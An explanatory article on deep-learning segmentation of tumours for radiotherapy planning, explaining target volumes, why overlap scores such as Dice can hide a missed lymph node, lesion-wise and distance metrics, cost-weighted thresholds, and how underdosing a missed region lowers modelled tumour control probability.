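# Uncertainty in medical image segmentation and the clinical consequences of missed tumour

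## How a tumour outline becomes a radiation dose

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation, which damages the DNA of the cells it passes through. Healthy cells repair much of that damage between sessions, but tumour cells repair less of it and eventually stop dividing and die. More than half of all cancer patients have a medical reason to receive radiotherapy, according to *Challenges for Quality Assurance of Target Volume Delineation in Clinical Trials* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2017).

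A radiotherapy machine follows a plan based on outlines of the tumour and healthy organs that a person or a program has drawn on a scan. Medical image segmentation produces these outlines by assigning each part of the scan to a structure such as tumour, spinal cord or salivary gland. Doctors long did this by hand, slice by slice, but neural networks now do a growing share. If an outline leaves out part of a tumour, that part may receive too little dose, which can lower the chance of cure.

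### From scan to treatment

Suppose a patient has a tumour at the base of the tongue and one enlarged lymph node in the neck. Planning starts with a CT scan of the patient lying in the exact position that will be used for treatment, with a restraint to keep the head still. Beddok, Lim and colleagues describe the steps that follow in *A Comprehensive Primer on Radiation Oncology for Non-Radiation Oncologists* (2023).

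The radiation oncologist outlines the gross tumour volume (GTV) on the planning scan, which often has an MRI or PET scan aligned to it. The GTV is the tumour that doctors can see or feel, with no margin added, and here it includes both the tongue tumour and the node. The oncologist then draws the clinical target volume (CTV) around the GTV to include tissue likely to hold microscopic deposits that no scan shows. The shape of the CTV depends on anatomy and on how that type of cancer tends to spread. In head and neck cancer, oncologists often divide the CTV into a high-risk part close to the GTV and a low-risk part further out. A final margin, for errors in positioning the patient and in the machine, expands the CTV into the planning target volume (PTV). After surgery there is no GTV to draw, so the CTV surrounds the place where the tumour was.

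The team also outlines the organs at risk, the healthy tissues whose dose it must limit. For this patient they include the spinal cord and the parotid glands, which make saliva. The planning software ignores any organ that nobody has outlined.

Medical physicists and dosimetrists then work out the dose, measured in gray (Gy). In intensity-modulated radiotherapy, the usual technique for curative treatment, they set goals for the dose and software searches for beams that meet them. A typical plan aims to give at least 95% of the target at least 95% of the dose the oncologist prescribed, while keeping the mean dose to the parotid gland below, say, 20 Gy. These goals can conflict when a tumour touches the gland. The oncologist then has to choose between covering the tumour fully, at the risk of a permanently dry mouth, and sparing the gland, at a higher risk that the cancer returns.

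To spare an organ next to a tumour, the dose has to fall off sharply just outside the target, which makes a wrong outline more harmful. Chang and colleagues describe a rectal cancer study in which four oncologists each outlined the CTV for ten patients. A plan made for one doctor's outline covered an average of 93.7% of another doctor's target with an older technique that shapes the dose less closely, and 86.5% with a modern rotating-arc technique. Shared drawing guidelines raised these averages to 96.6% and 94.5%.

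Most treatments deliver about 2 Gy per session over 10 to 35 sessions. Before a session, staff can take a quick scan on the treatment table, compare it with the planning scan and shift the patient into place. This corrects the patient's position but does not change the outline. Unless someone redraws the target during the course, any tumour outside it stays outside at every session.

### What a segmentation network produces

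A CT scan is a three-dimensional grid of small volume elements, called voxels, each with a brightness value. Developers train a segmentation network on scans in which people have labelled every voxel with the structure it belongs to, and the network learns to predict these labels for new scans.

The most common network design is the U-Net. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the image step by step so that the network can relate each region to its surroundings, which are often the only way to tell whether a grey patch in the neck is muscle, node or tumour. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the result back to full size. Skip connections link the two halves directly and carry across fine detail that the shrinking would otherwise lose. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology* (2026) still counts the three-dimensional U-Net as a widely adopted baseline, although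 hybrids with transformers, a newer type of network, have been better at outlining tumours with complicated shapes.

The software outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each voxel, which users read as the probability that the voxel belongs to the tumour. Voxels above a chosen threshold form the mask, the set of voxels that the software labels as tumour. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, adds a voxel at 0.4 to the mask. The contour that the oncologist sees on the screen is the edge of the mask.

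A false-negative voxel is one that belongs to the tumour but lies outside the mask, and a false-positive voxel is healthy tissue inside it. Lowering the threshold can only add voxels to the mask, so it never increases the number of false negatives or reduces the number of false positives. The choice of threshold therefore depends partly on a clinical judgement about how much healthy tissue it is worth irradiating to avoid leaving tumour out. Erdur, Rusche and colleagues (2024) caution in *Deep learning for autosegmentation for radiotherapy treatment planning* that networks are often overconfident, so fewer than 99 in 100 voxels marked 0.99 may actually be tumour. Clinicians can read the probabilities as measures of confidence only after calibration, which brings them into line with observed frequencies.

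### Three kinds of miss

The effect of false-negative voxels on the patient depends on where they lie. The software may find the tongue tumour but draw its boundary a few millimetres too tight all the way round. It may outline the bulk of the tumour but leave out a lobe that extends towards the palate. Or it may outline the tongue tumour perfectly but leave the lymph node unmarked, so that an entire lesion is missed.

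Counting missed voxels is a poor way to rank these errors. If a contour runs 3 mm inside the true edge of a spherical tumour 30 mm across, the mask omits 49% of the tumour's voxels, yet a 5 mm margin around the mask still reaches 2 mm beyond the true edge. If the mask instead fits that tumour exactly but omits a separate node 10 mm across, less than 4% of the tumour voxels are missing, but the margin covers none of the node if it lies a few centimetres away.

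The arithmetic behind a real margin shows how much of a boundary error it can absorb. Moran, Roche and colleagues (2026), in *Determination of institute-specific CTV-to-PTV prostate margins*, calculated the margin for prostate treatments at Cork University Hospital with a standard formula:

$$M = 2.5\,\Sigma + 1.64\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma_p^2} - \sigma_p\right)$$

Here Σ is the spread of systematic errors, which stay the same at every session, σ is the spread of random errors, which change from day to day, and σₚ describes the blur at the beam's edge. Systematic errors get more weight because they shift the dose in the same direction each time. Towards the patient's head, Σ was 2.58 mm and contributed 6.45 mm to the margin, while random errors added about 1 mm. The full margin ranged from 4 mm sideways to 7.5 mm towards the head.

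Outlining error was the largest component of Σ in every direction. Towards the head it was 1.94 mm, and removing it would shrink the margin there by about 2 mm. A PTV therefore makes some allowance for a boundary drawn too tight. But Moran and colleagues estimated that component by having two experienced oncologists outline ten prostates twice each, which measures how much outlines differ when people agree about what they are drawing. The estimate does not account for a forgotten lobe or node. The factor of 2.5 is also meant to give adequate coverage in 90% of treatments, so coverage can fall short in the rest.

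When a mask omits a lobe of the tumour, the margin covers only the strip of the lobe next to the mask. A missed lesion gets no margin because there is no outline to expand. Our patient's node might still fall inside the low-risk CTV and receive some dose, though usually less than oncologists prescribe for visible tumour.

The margins that can compensate for outlines drawn too tightly are shrinking, because daily imaging lets departments position patients more precisely. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), clinicians can no longer count on the traditional large margins to protect against contouring errors. When a contouring error uses up part of the margin, less is left for the positioning errors it was meant to cover.

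People miss whole lesions too. In a lung cancer study that Chang and colleagues review, five clinicians outlined the tumour and affected lymph nodes of eight patients. When the group later went over the cases together, they found that the clinicians had left out 37% of the involved node regions.

### How far experts disagree

Calling a voxel a false negative requires knowing that it is tumour. In radiotherapy there is usually no specimen to check against, because the tumour stays in the body. The standard is instead a reference contour drawn by an expert, and the Royal College of Radiologists describes such contours as only a surrogate for the truth.

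Researchers sometimes merge several outlines of a tumour into one. In *Multidisciplinary approach to target volume delineation in locally recurrent rectal cancer* (2025), the reference for the radiologists' outlines contained every voxel that more than half of them had marked as tumour. A more inclusive version contained every voxel that at least one radiologist had marked. Both versions depend on a threshold, applied to votes instead of probabilities, and a different threshold would change which voxels count as missed.

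Physicians can differ widely in how they outline the same tumour. *Interobserver variability in organ delineation on radiotherapy treatment planning for nasopharyngeal carcinoma* (2025) compared how four physicians outlined the gross tumour volume (GTV) of cancers behind the nose. Their average Dice score, which measures overlap and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was below 0.6. On average, each physician drew a volume 19 to 31 cubic centimetres larger than a standard volume of about 30 cubic centimetres. The same physicians scored above 0.8 for organs with clear edges, such as the brainstem, jaw and eyes.

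Agreement on outlines varies widely between tumours. *Radiotherapy quality assurance in the PRO-GLIO trial* (2026) reports a median Dice score of 0.92 for the CTV of two brain tumour cases outlined by specialists at twelve Scandinavian institutions. *Radiotherapy quality assurance program of ongoing clinical trial* (2025) reports a mean of 0.278 for the GTV across centres treating recurrent ovarian cancer. In one case, where the tumour had seeded in the abdomen, the mean was 0.005, so the centres had in effect marked different tissue.

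Some of this disagreement arises because specialists are trained to worry about different things. In a French study of ten lung cancer patients, radiologists drew smaller volumes than radiation oncologists did. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because radiologists need the tumour's exact extent to judge whether a surgeon can remove it, while radiation oncologists mainly fear leaving some of it out and so include doubtful areas. A network trained on one group's drawings will tend to reproduce that group's habits, and will seem to make errors when the other group judges it.

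### Two sources of uncertainty

Researchers divide the uncertainty of a network's outline into two types. Korreman and Ren (2025) explain both with clinical cases in *Understanding and leveraging uncertainties in autosegmentation for radiotherapy*.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the image or in the labels. If poor contrast makes the edge of the tongue tumour hard to distinguish from the surrounding muscle, experts will draw the boundary in different places, and training the network on a thousand more scans of the same quality will not resolve where it lies. A different kind of scan may help, though aligning the two scans introduces errors.

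Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what the model has learned. A network trained on typical throat cancers may fail on a tumour that has grown into the spine, because its training data included few or no such tumours. Adding more examples of them to the training data helps.

Korreman and Ren associate aleatoric uncertainty mostly with individual voxels along unclear boundaries, and epistemic uncertainty with whole patients or larger regions. This suggests that ambiguous images should mostly produce misplaced edges, while unfamiliar anatomy should more often lead to a missed lobe or lesion. The link between type of uncertainty and type of miss is only rough, since a small node can also be missed in a noisy scan. Korreman and Ren call the division between the two uncertainties approximate, and note that recent studies question whether they can be measured separately at all.

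Commercial software for outlining organs can perform worse on unusual cases. Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, compared one program's outlines on ordinary chest scans with its outlines on scans of patients who had a pacemaker or a collapsed lung. Reviewers rejected 10% of the aorta outlines in the ordinary cases and 60% in the unusual ones. For the oesophagus, they rejected 16% and 40%. Gaps in the training data are a plausible cause, but the manufacturer did not disclose what data it had used.

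### Where software draws the outlines now

Healthy organs look similar across patients, and many have clear edges, so both types of uncertainty tend to be smaller for them than for tumours. They are also the first structures that hospitals have used software to outline.

In Britain, 39 National Health Service (NHS) trusts had some AI contouring in summer 2024, according to *Radiotherapy*, a written answer to Parliament by the health minister Ashley Dalton (2025), who added that nobody knew in what share of cases they used it. By 2026 such systems were "rapidly becoming more widely used", according to *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein, 2026). *Contouring in transition* (Vorbach, Putz and colleagues, 2025), a survey in German-speaking countries in mid-2024, found that 107 of 163 respondents, about two thirds, used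 AI contouring in routine care. *ROECSG report* (Sohn, Knill and colleagues, 2026), an American survey from the second half of 2025, found that 68 of 80 respondents used AI, 60 of them for contouring. Both surveys relied on volunteers. Only 12% of the people invited to the German-language survey took part, and Sohn and colleagues think their figure overstates use in the field as a whole.

AI outlines of organs are mostly good enough to use as a starting point. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) reports reviewers' ratings of 396 sets of AI contours from NHS departments. About 16% needed no edits, 64% needed only minor ones, and 3.5% needed major changes. British guidance requires a professional to check every outline, and whoever approves it is responsible for it.

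Software outlines targets less often than it outlines organs at risk. NICE, which assesses health technologies for the NHS, describes the available tools as outlining organs at risk and "sometimes" target volumes. In a survey by Vorbach and colleagues, more than 90% of users used software to outline organs in the head and neck, chest, abdomen and pelvis. For the CTV, 44% of these users said their software could not help, 34% saw no benefit, and 22% said it saved them time.

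## Why a high overlap score can hide missed tumour

Before a hospital can rely on software to outline tumours, someone has to measure how closely its masks match reference contours. Researchers most often report the Dice score, which measures overlap. A mask can score close to the maximum and still miss an entire small tumour. Other measures detect that kind of error, but each has its own limitations.

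### Counting voxels

The patient described earlier has a tongue tumour and one affected lymph node. Suppose the tumour fills 30 ml, the node 0.5 ml and the scanned region 1,000 ml. The software outlines the tongue tumour perfectly but leaves out the node.

The mask then includes 30 ml of tumour voxels, the true positives (TP), and misses the 0.5 ml node, whose voxels are the false negatives (FN). It includes no healthy tissue, so it has no false positives (FP). The other 969.5 ml is healthy tissue outside the mask, the true negatives (TN).

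Voxel accuracy is the share of all voxels with the right label:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN} = \frac{30 + 969.5}{1000} = 99.95\%$$

This accuracy figure means little because most of the region is healthy. An empty mask, which marks no tumour, would still be 97% accurate. The problem is worse in whole-body scans. In autoPET III, a public collection of 1,611 PET scans, tumour makes up only 0.028% of the voxels, according to *UnionCE* (2026). An empty mask would label 99.97% of those voxels correctly.

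The Dice score ignores the true negatives:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{60}{60.5} = 0.992$$

An empty mask correctly gets a Dice score of 0. But every tumour voxel carries the same weight, so a large tumour affects the score far more than a small one. *Every Component Counts* (2024) demonstrates this with three spheres of different sizes. Gradually erasing the smallest sphere from an otherwise perfect mask barely changed the overall Dice score, but it lowered the average of the three spheres' separate Dice scores to about 66%.

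Dice also gives both kinds of error the same weight. If our patient's mask had included the node and, by mistake, 0.5 ml of healthy tissue, it would still have scored 0.992. Two further measures separate the errors:

$$\text{Voxel false-negative rate} = \frac{FN}{TP + FN} = \frac{0.5}{30.5} = 1.6\%$$

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{30}{30} = 100\%$$

The voxel false-negative rate measures missed tumour directly, but a rate of 1.6% still looks harmless, even when the missed tumour is in a lymph node that a margin around the tongue tumour might not reach.

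### Counting lesions

Lesion-wise sensitivity gives each separate tumour equal weight:

$$\text{Lesion-wise sensitivity} = \frac{\text{reference lesions detected}}{\text{all reference lesions}} = \frac{1}{2} = 50\%$$

To check a mask lesion by lesion, a program groups touching tumour voxels in the reference into lesions and tests whether the mask has found each one. *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models* (Basit, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) argues for this kind of check in multiple sclerosis, where doctors track the number of brain lesions and watch for new ones. On two example scans, a widely used network had a reasonable-looking Dice score of around 0.78, but the lesion-by-lesion check showed that it had missed lesions, most of them small.

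Lesion-wise sensitivity can also hide missed tumour. If the mask included the node but omitted a 6 ml lobe of the tongue tumour, lesion-wise sensitivity would be 100%, although 20% of the tumour volume was missing. A radiotherapy department therefore needs to know both the voxel rate, which measures how much tumour lies outside the mask, and the lesion rate, which measures how many tumours have no mask.

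Published sensitivities are also hard to compare, because researchers disagree about when a lesion counts as found. *Longitudinal deep learning-based segmentation of multiple sclerosis lesions* accepts an overlap of a single voxel. Others require a minimum ratio of the overlap to the combined volume of the two outlines. The ratio must exceed 0.1 in *UnionCE*, 0.2 in the main analysis of *LesionSCynth* (a study of spinal cord lesions), and 0.35 in the study by Basit and colleagues. If our patient's mask covered 0.08 ml of the node and nothing around it, the ratio would be 0.16. The node would count as found under the first two rules and missed under the other two.

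A network can also raise its sensitivity by marking more suspicious spots, many of them healthy tissue, so researchers report false detections alongside sensitivity. *LesionSCynth* compares models at the threshold where each produces an average of one false detection per image. In *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026), a new training method combined with a filter for tiny spots found 84.5% of lesions with 3.3 false detections per scan. A standard method without the filter found 83.5% with 5.4 false detections per scan.

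Training that scores a network lesion by lesion does not always improve its overall results. *Learning to Look Closer* (2025) tested this method. On a set of brain tumour scans, the network found more lesions, but false detections rose so much that its combined lesion score fell.

### Measuring distances

The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart two outlines are at their worst point. A single stray voxel can determine the result, so researchers usually replace the maximum with the 95th percentile:

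$$HD_{95} = \max\left(d_{95}(R \to M),\; d_{95}(M \to R)\right)$$

Here R is the surface of the reference and M is the surface of the mask. The distance d₉₅(R→M) is the smallest d for which at least 95% of R lies within d of M, and d₉₅(M→R) is the same with R and M swapped. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2025) define these distances by share of surface in this way in *MeshMetrics*.

A distance measure such as HD95 can reveal errors that hardly change the overlap score. The software that Tozuka and colleagues tested sometimes ended its outline of the oesophagus too early. The missing slices had little effect on the Dice score but raised HD95 sharply.

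The size of our patient's node determines whether it affects HD95. Suppose the tumour and the node are spheres with centres 5 cm apart. The node then makes up 6.1% of the reference surface, just over the 5% that HD95 excludes, and HD95 is 28 mm. A 0.3 ml node would make up 4.4%, and HD95 would be zero.

The score also depends on the software that calculates it. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, examined eleven open-source tools and found that they use several formulas under the same name. Some tools pool the distances from both directions before taking the percentile, a formula that *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) also gives. The 0.5 ml node accounts for about 3% of the pooled surface, so this formula gives zero. Another tool averages the values from the two directions, which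 gives 14 mm.

On real scans, the tools' HD95 values for the same pair of outlines sometimes differed by more than 100 mm. One tool returned a Hausdorff distance of zero for an empty mask, the same result as for a perfect match.

The table compares the mask that misses the node with two useless ones, counting any overlap as detection.

| Measure | Node missed | Empty mask | Everything marked as tumour |
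|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel accuracy | 99.95% | 97% | 3% |
| Dice score | 0.992 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Voxel false-negative rate | 1.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Precision | 100% | undefined | 3% |
| Lesion-wise sensitivity | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| HD95 | 28, 14 or 0 mm, depending on the formula | undefined | depends on the shape of the region |

### Missed lesions in PET scans

Real scans produce the same pattern. *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models* (Kataria, Sabin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Dice reveals errors in metabolic tumour volume, the total volume of tumour visible on a PET scan. Researchers have studied this volume as a way to estimate prognosis and assess treatment. The study used 1,014 whole-body scans from 900 patients, 489 of whom had visible tumours. Its main analysis tested LesionTracer, the winner of the autoPET III competition. For each scan, it used a version of the model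 whose final stage of training excluded that patient.

Patients with higher Dice scores generally had smaller volume errors (rank correlation −0.75), but the two measures often gave conflicting results for individual patients. Kataria and colleagues used illustrative cut-offs of 0.80 for the Dice score and 25% for the volume error. By these cut-offs, 41 patients had a good Dice score but a large volume error, and another 41 had a poor Dice score but a small volume error. Together they made up 17% of the group.

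The disagreement arises partly because volume error is the difference between false-positive and false-negative volume, while Dice depends on their sum. A mask that misses 5 ml of tumour and adds 5 ml of healthy tissue has the correct total volume. About a third of the wrongly labelled volume cancelled in this way. This cancellation does not help in radiotherapy, because irradiating healthy tissue in one place does not treat tumour missed in another.

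LesionTracer missed at least one lesion entirely in 67% of patients. Yet in the median patient, entirely missed lesions made up only 0.3% of the tumour volume, while volume errors on the lesions it found amounted to 15.7%. It missed 55% of lesions under 15 mm across and 9% of those over 30 mm.

Kataria and colleagues also compared five released models. The models ranked in the same order by average Dice score and by average volume error, but in a different order by number of missed lesions. The model with the highest Dice score, 0.896, missed 2,657 of 8,620 lesions, while the model with the third-highest, 0.877, missed 1,948. All five missed the same 1,620 lesions, so even a mask that combined everything they marked would have left these out. Nine in ten of these lesions were both small and faint.

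These figures may overstate the models' performance because all five had trained on the same scans. Even the LesionTracer versions in the main analysis had been trained on them, with the tumours labelled, at an earlier stage. On the other hand, some of the smallest missed lesions may be fragments left over from how people drew the reference, although the models also missed some of the same lesions larger than 1 ml. LesionTracer did no better on 597 scans with PSMA, a tracer for prostate cancer, where it missed at least one lesion in 69% of patients with tumours. The study did not test whether the misses would have changed anyone's treatment.

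### Choosing a set of measures

Current advice on choosing measures comes largely from *Metrics Reloaded* by Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022). A consortium of 73 specialists in imaging, machine learning, statistics and medicine developed it through workshops and repeated surveys, and more than 75% of them had to agree on each part. The consortium relied on expert consensus because, as it acknowledges, there is no independent standard for which measure is best.

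Users first describe their task, including how large the structures are and whether their exact boundaries matter, as they do in radiotherapy. For outlining a structure, the default is an overlap measure such as Dice together with a boundary measure. If the task also requires telling separate lesions apart, users should also measure how many lesions the software detects. They should calculate scores for each image before averaging, because voxels from the same image are not independent.

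The lesion count matters because our patient's mask scores very well on both overlap and boundary measures despite missing the node. Where reference contours are imprecise, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend the normalised surface distance as the boundary measure, which is the share of the two surfaces that lies within a set tolerance of each other. With a tolerance of 2 mm and the same two spheres, the mask without the node scores 97%.

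In *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025) report that between 2018 and 2022, the organisers of a quarter of biomedical image analysis competitions justified their choice of measure by saying that others used it, and more than half gave no reason. Reinke and colleagues warn that a leading program could score highly on brain scans while consistently missing small tumours that matter to the patient.

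### Giving the two errors different costs

Developers use measures such as overlap to assess a mask after the software has made it. They can also weigh missed tumour against healthy tissue wrongly marked as tumour beforehand, by assigning a penalty to each error and calculating the threshold from those penalties.

The usual approach is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, a rule that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out for classification in general. Let c_FN be the cost of leaving out a tumour voxel and c_FP the cost of including a healthy one. If a voxel has probability p of being tumour, including it costs (1 − p)c_FP on average, and leaving it out costs p·c_FN. Including it is cheaper when

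$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

If missing a tumour voxel is as bad as including a healthy one, the threshold is 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

Weighting errors by their severity can reverse a ranking by Dice. Our patient's mask misses the 0.5 ml node and has a Dice score of 0.992. A mask that includes the node but also takes in 4 ml of healthy tissue has a lower score, 0.938. But if missing 1 ml of tumour counts as nine times as bad as including 1 ml of healthy tissue, the first mask's errors total 4.5 units and the second's total 4.

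For tasks where one kind of error matters more, Maier-Hein and colleagues suggest the F-beta score, a version of Dice that gives false negatives β² times the weight of false positives:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2 FN + FP}$$

With β = 3, which matches the 9 to 1 ratio, the mask that includes the node scores 0.987 and the mask that misses it scores 0.985. The extra weight on false negatives ranks the masks correctly, but the difference is too small to make the missing node conspicuous.

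The threshold formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If an overconfident network gives a doubtful voxel a probability of 0.02 when 0.15 would be right, a threshold of 0.1 leaves that voxel out. Probabilities can also mislead when tumour is more or less common in the clinic than in the training data. When the probabilities are not calibrated, developers have to correct them or search for a better threshold on labelled cases, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains.

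A low threshold also misses a lesion if the network gives it a very low probability of being tumour. If every voxel of the node has a probability of 0.01, the node is left out of the mask at a threshold of 0.1 as well as at 0.5. A threshold low enough to include it would also include large amounts of healthy tissue elsewhere.

The formula also applies the same error penalties to every voxel, though the harm an error does to a patient depends on its location. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each case can have its own threshold when the penalties vary. In radiotherapy, that could mean a higher threshold beside the spinal cord than beside muscle.

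### When false positives matter more

Irradiating some healthy tissue is usually better than underdosing tumour, which is the reason both for adding margins and for putting false negatives first. But a limit on false negatives alone is easy to satisfy. A mask that marks the whole region as tumour misses none of it, yet no one could safely treat a patient with it. Even extending a mask 3 mm beyond a spherical 30 ml tumour on all sides adds 16 ml, more than half the tumour's volume, and in the neck some of that could be salivary gland or jawbone. Any limit on missed tumour therefore needs a second measure, such as precision or the volume of healthy tissue inside the mask.

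Leaving out part of an organ at risk, rather than part of a tumour, can hide an excessive dose to the organ. Tozuka and colleagues compared doses calculated from software outlines and from clinicians' outlines in 34 men who had pelvic radiotherapy. In one man, the software omitted the part of the rectum next to the target, where the dose was highest. The calculated dose to the most heavily irradiated 2% of the rectum was therefore 4.25 Gy too low, and a plan that exceeded the dose limit appeared to meet it.

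The opposite error was more common. Six plans that met the same limit with the clinicians' outlines failed it with the software's. The software tended to draw the rectum and bladder too small, so the heavily irradiated part made up a larger share of the outlined organ. A planner who trusted such a result might reduce the dose near the tumour unnecessarily. An organ outline that is too large can cause similar harm if it extends into the tumour, because the planning software will then count part of the tumour as tissue to spare.

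False positives should be limited more tightly than false negatives when acting on healthy tissue would do more damage than leaving some diseased tissue out of the mask. This can be true for a voxel of uncertain tumour right beside the spinal cord, and also in diagnosis. Basit and colleagues point out that even a few false lesions can lead doctors to diagnose multiple sclerosis in someone without it, although missed lesions can also cause a wrong diagnosis.

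In *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, Mossina and Friedrich (2025) developed a method that shrinks each mask, either by raising the threshold or by trimming the edge, until false positives are unlikely to exceed a set share of the original mask. They tested it on images of polyps, growths on the lining of the bowel. A useless empty mask would also meet this limit, because it contains no false positives.

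The tighter the limit on false positives, the more real polyp the method discarded. Correctly marked polyp made up 87% of the original masks on average. When false positives were limited to 1% of the original mask in nine images out of ten, the correctly marked polyp that remained fell to 53% of the original mask if the method raised the threshold, and to 25% if it trimmed the edge. In some images where the original mask had almost no false positives, shrinking it removed only real polyp.

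The 9 to 1 ratio above is only an illustration. A realistic ratio for radiotherapy would have to reflect how much an untreated region lowers the tumour control probability (the modelled chance that the dose eliminates the tumour) and how much extra dose harms nearby organs.

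## How underdosing a missed region changes the chance of tumour control

Researchers estimate how much missing part of a tumour lowers the patient's chance of cure. They work out what dose the missed region receives, combine the doses across the whole tumour into a single number, and convert that number into a tumour control probability (TCP). The estimate depends on where the missed region lies and, to a worrying degree, on the choice of model.

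### How the dose falls with distance

Suppose a clinic treats our patient's tongue tumour with the doses and margin used for cancers behind the nose in *Impacts of volumetric vs. anatomical accuracies in GTV segmentation for nasopharyngeal carcinoma* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The plan prescribes 70 Gy to the outlined tumour and a 5 mm margin around it, and 54 Gy to nearby tissue that may hold microscopic spread.

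Missed tumour inside the margin still receives about 70 Gy if the patient is positioned correctly. Any part of a missed lobe or node that lies beyond the margin but within the lower-dose region receives about 54 Gy. Outside both regions there is no planned minimum dose, so missed tumour receives only what the beams deposit on their way to other tissue.

### From dose to tumour control

A tumour with a missed region receives an uneven dose. The equivalent uniform dose (EUD) is the even dose that would have the same effect on it:

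$$\text{EUD} = \left(\sum_i v_i D_i^{\,a}\right)^{1/a}$$

Here vᵢ is the share of the tumour's volume that receives dose Dᵢ, and the exponent a controls how much weight low doses get. With a = 1, the EUD is the mean dose. For tumours, researchers use negative values of a, which bring the EUD closer to the lowest dose.

A second formula converts the EUD into a chance of control:

$$\text{TCP} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{TCD_{50}}{\text{EUD}}\right)^{4\gamma_{50}}}$$

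TCD₅₀ is the uniform dose that controls half of such tumours, and γ₅₀ describes how steeply control rises with dose. Near TCD₅₀, a 1% increase in dose raises the tumour control probability (TCP) by about γ₅₀ percentage points. Lu and colleagues set TCD₅₀ to 61.59 Gy, γ₅₀ to 3.38 and a to −10.

With these values, an even 70 Gy gives a TCP of 85%. Now suppose that 5% of the tumour lies outside the mask and receives only 50 Gy:

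$$\text{EUD} = \left(0.95 \times 70^{-10} + 0.05 \times 50^{-10}\right)^{-1/10} = 64.1\ \text{Gy}$$

The TCP drops to 63%, although the mean dose falls by only 1 Gy. If the missed 5% receives 60 Gy instead, the EUD is 68.8 Gy and the TCP is 82%.

The small cold region dominates the sum because the exponent is negative. Since 70 Gy is 1.4 times 50 Gy, each millilitre at 50 Gy counts 1.4¹⁰, or about 29, times as much as a millilitre at 70 Gy. The biological reason is that a tumour can regrow from cells that survive in one place, even if the treatment kills all the others. Extra dose elsewhere therefore helps little. In this example, even an unlimited dose to the other 95% of the tumour could not raise the TCP above 77%.

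Our patient's missed node makes up 1.6% of the total tumour volume, so the mask has a Dice score of 0.992 regardless of the dose the node receives. If we model the tumour and the node as one target, the TCP falls from 85% to 81% when the node receives 54 Gy, to 37% when it receives 40 Gy, and below 2% when it receives 30 Gy.

### How much depends on the exponent

Lu and colleagues chose a = −10 to emphasise low-dose regions. The table shows how other values of a would change the result for the same example, in which 5% of the tumour receives a reduced dose and the rest receives 70 Gy.

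| Exponent a | EUD, 5% at 60 Gy | TCP | EUD, 5% at 50 Gy | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean dose) | 69.5 Gy | 84% | 69.0 Gy | 82% |
| −5 | 69.2 Gy | 83% | 67.3 Gy | 77% |
| −8 | 69.0 Gy | 82% | 65.6 Gy | 70% |
| −10 | 68.8 Gy | 82% | 64.1 Gy | 63% |
| −20 | 67.5 Gy | 78% | 58.0 Gy | 31% |

The choice of exponent hardly affects the TCP when the shortfall is mild, but it matters more as the dose to the missed region falls. At 50 Gy, the TCP ranges from 31% to 82% depending on the exponent. If the missed node received 40 Gy, a = −5 would give a TCP of 75% rather than 37%. The modelled TCP is therefore least reliable when a lesion far from the target is missed entirely, although any negative exponent gives a TCP of zero if part of the tumour receives no dose.

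The formulas also give every millilitre of the target equal weight, so they could underestimate the harm from missing a region dense with tumour cells and overestimate it for a region with few.

### Outlines of cancers behind the nose

Lu and colleagues applied these formulas to doctors' outlines of tumours. Three radiation oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, independently outlined the tumours of 16 patients on CT scans with MRI aligned to them. A senior radiologist drew the reference outlines. The researchers made a treatment plan for each of the oncologists' 48 outlines and calculated the dose each plan would give to the radiologist's target.

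On average, the plans delivered at least 70.1 Gy to 95% of the target the oncologists had outlined, and the tumour control probability (TCP) was 88%. For the radiologist's target, the dose reaching 95% of the volume was 7.4 Gy lower and the average TCP was 71%. A clinician checking one of these plans would have seen only the higher figures, because planning software reports the dose only for the outline it has.

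| Oncologist | Reference tumour inside the outline (median) | Share of the outline that was tumour (median) | Outlined volume relative to the reference (mean) | Mean loss of TCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 70% | 1.28 | 15 points |
| 2 | 85% | 47% | 2.10 | 11 points |
| 3 | 64% | 54% | 1.29 | 25 points |

Oncologist 2 drew the least precise outlines, with more than half of the outlined region lying outside the reference, but missed the least tumour and had the smallest loss of TCP. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but this order is what we would expect from the EUD formula, because underdosed tumour lowers the EUD and irradiated healthy tissue does not affect it.

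All three oncologists outlined more tissue than the radiologist on average and still missed tumour, because they put the extra volume in the wrong places. Oncologist 3 drew about twice the reference volume in the lower part of the tumour, but 12% less than the reference in the upper part, near the base of the skull, where the anatomy is more complicated.

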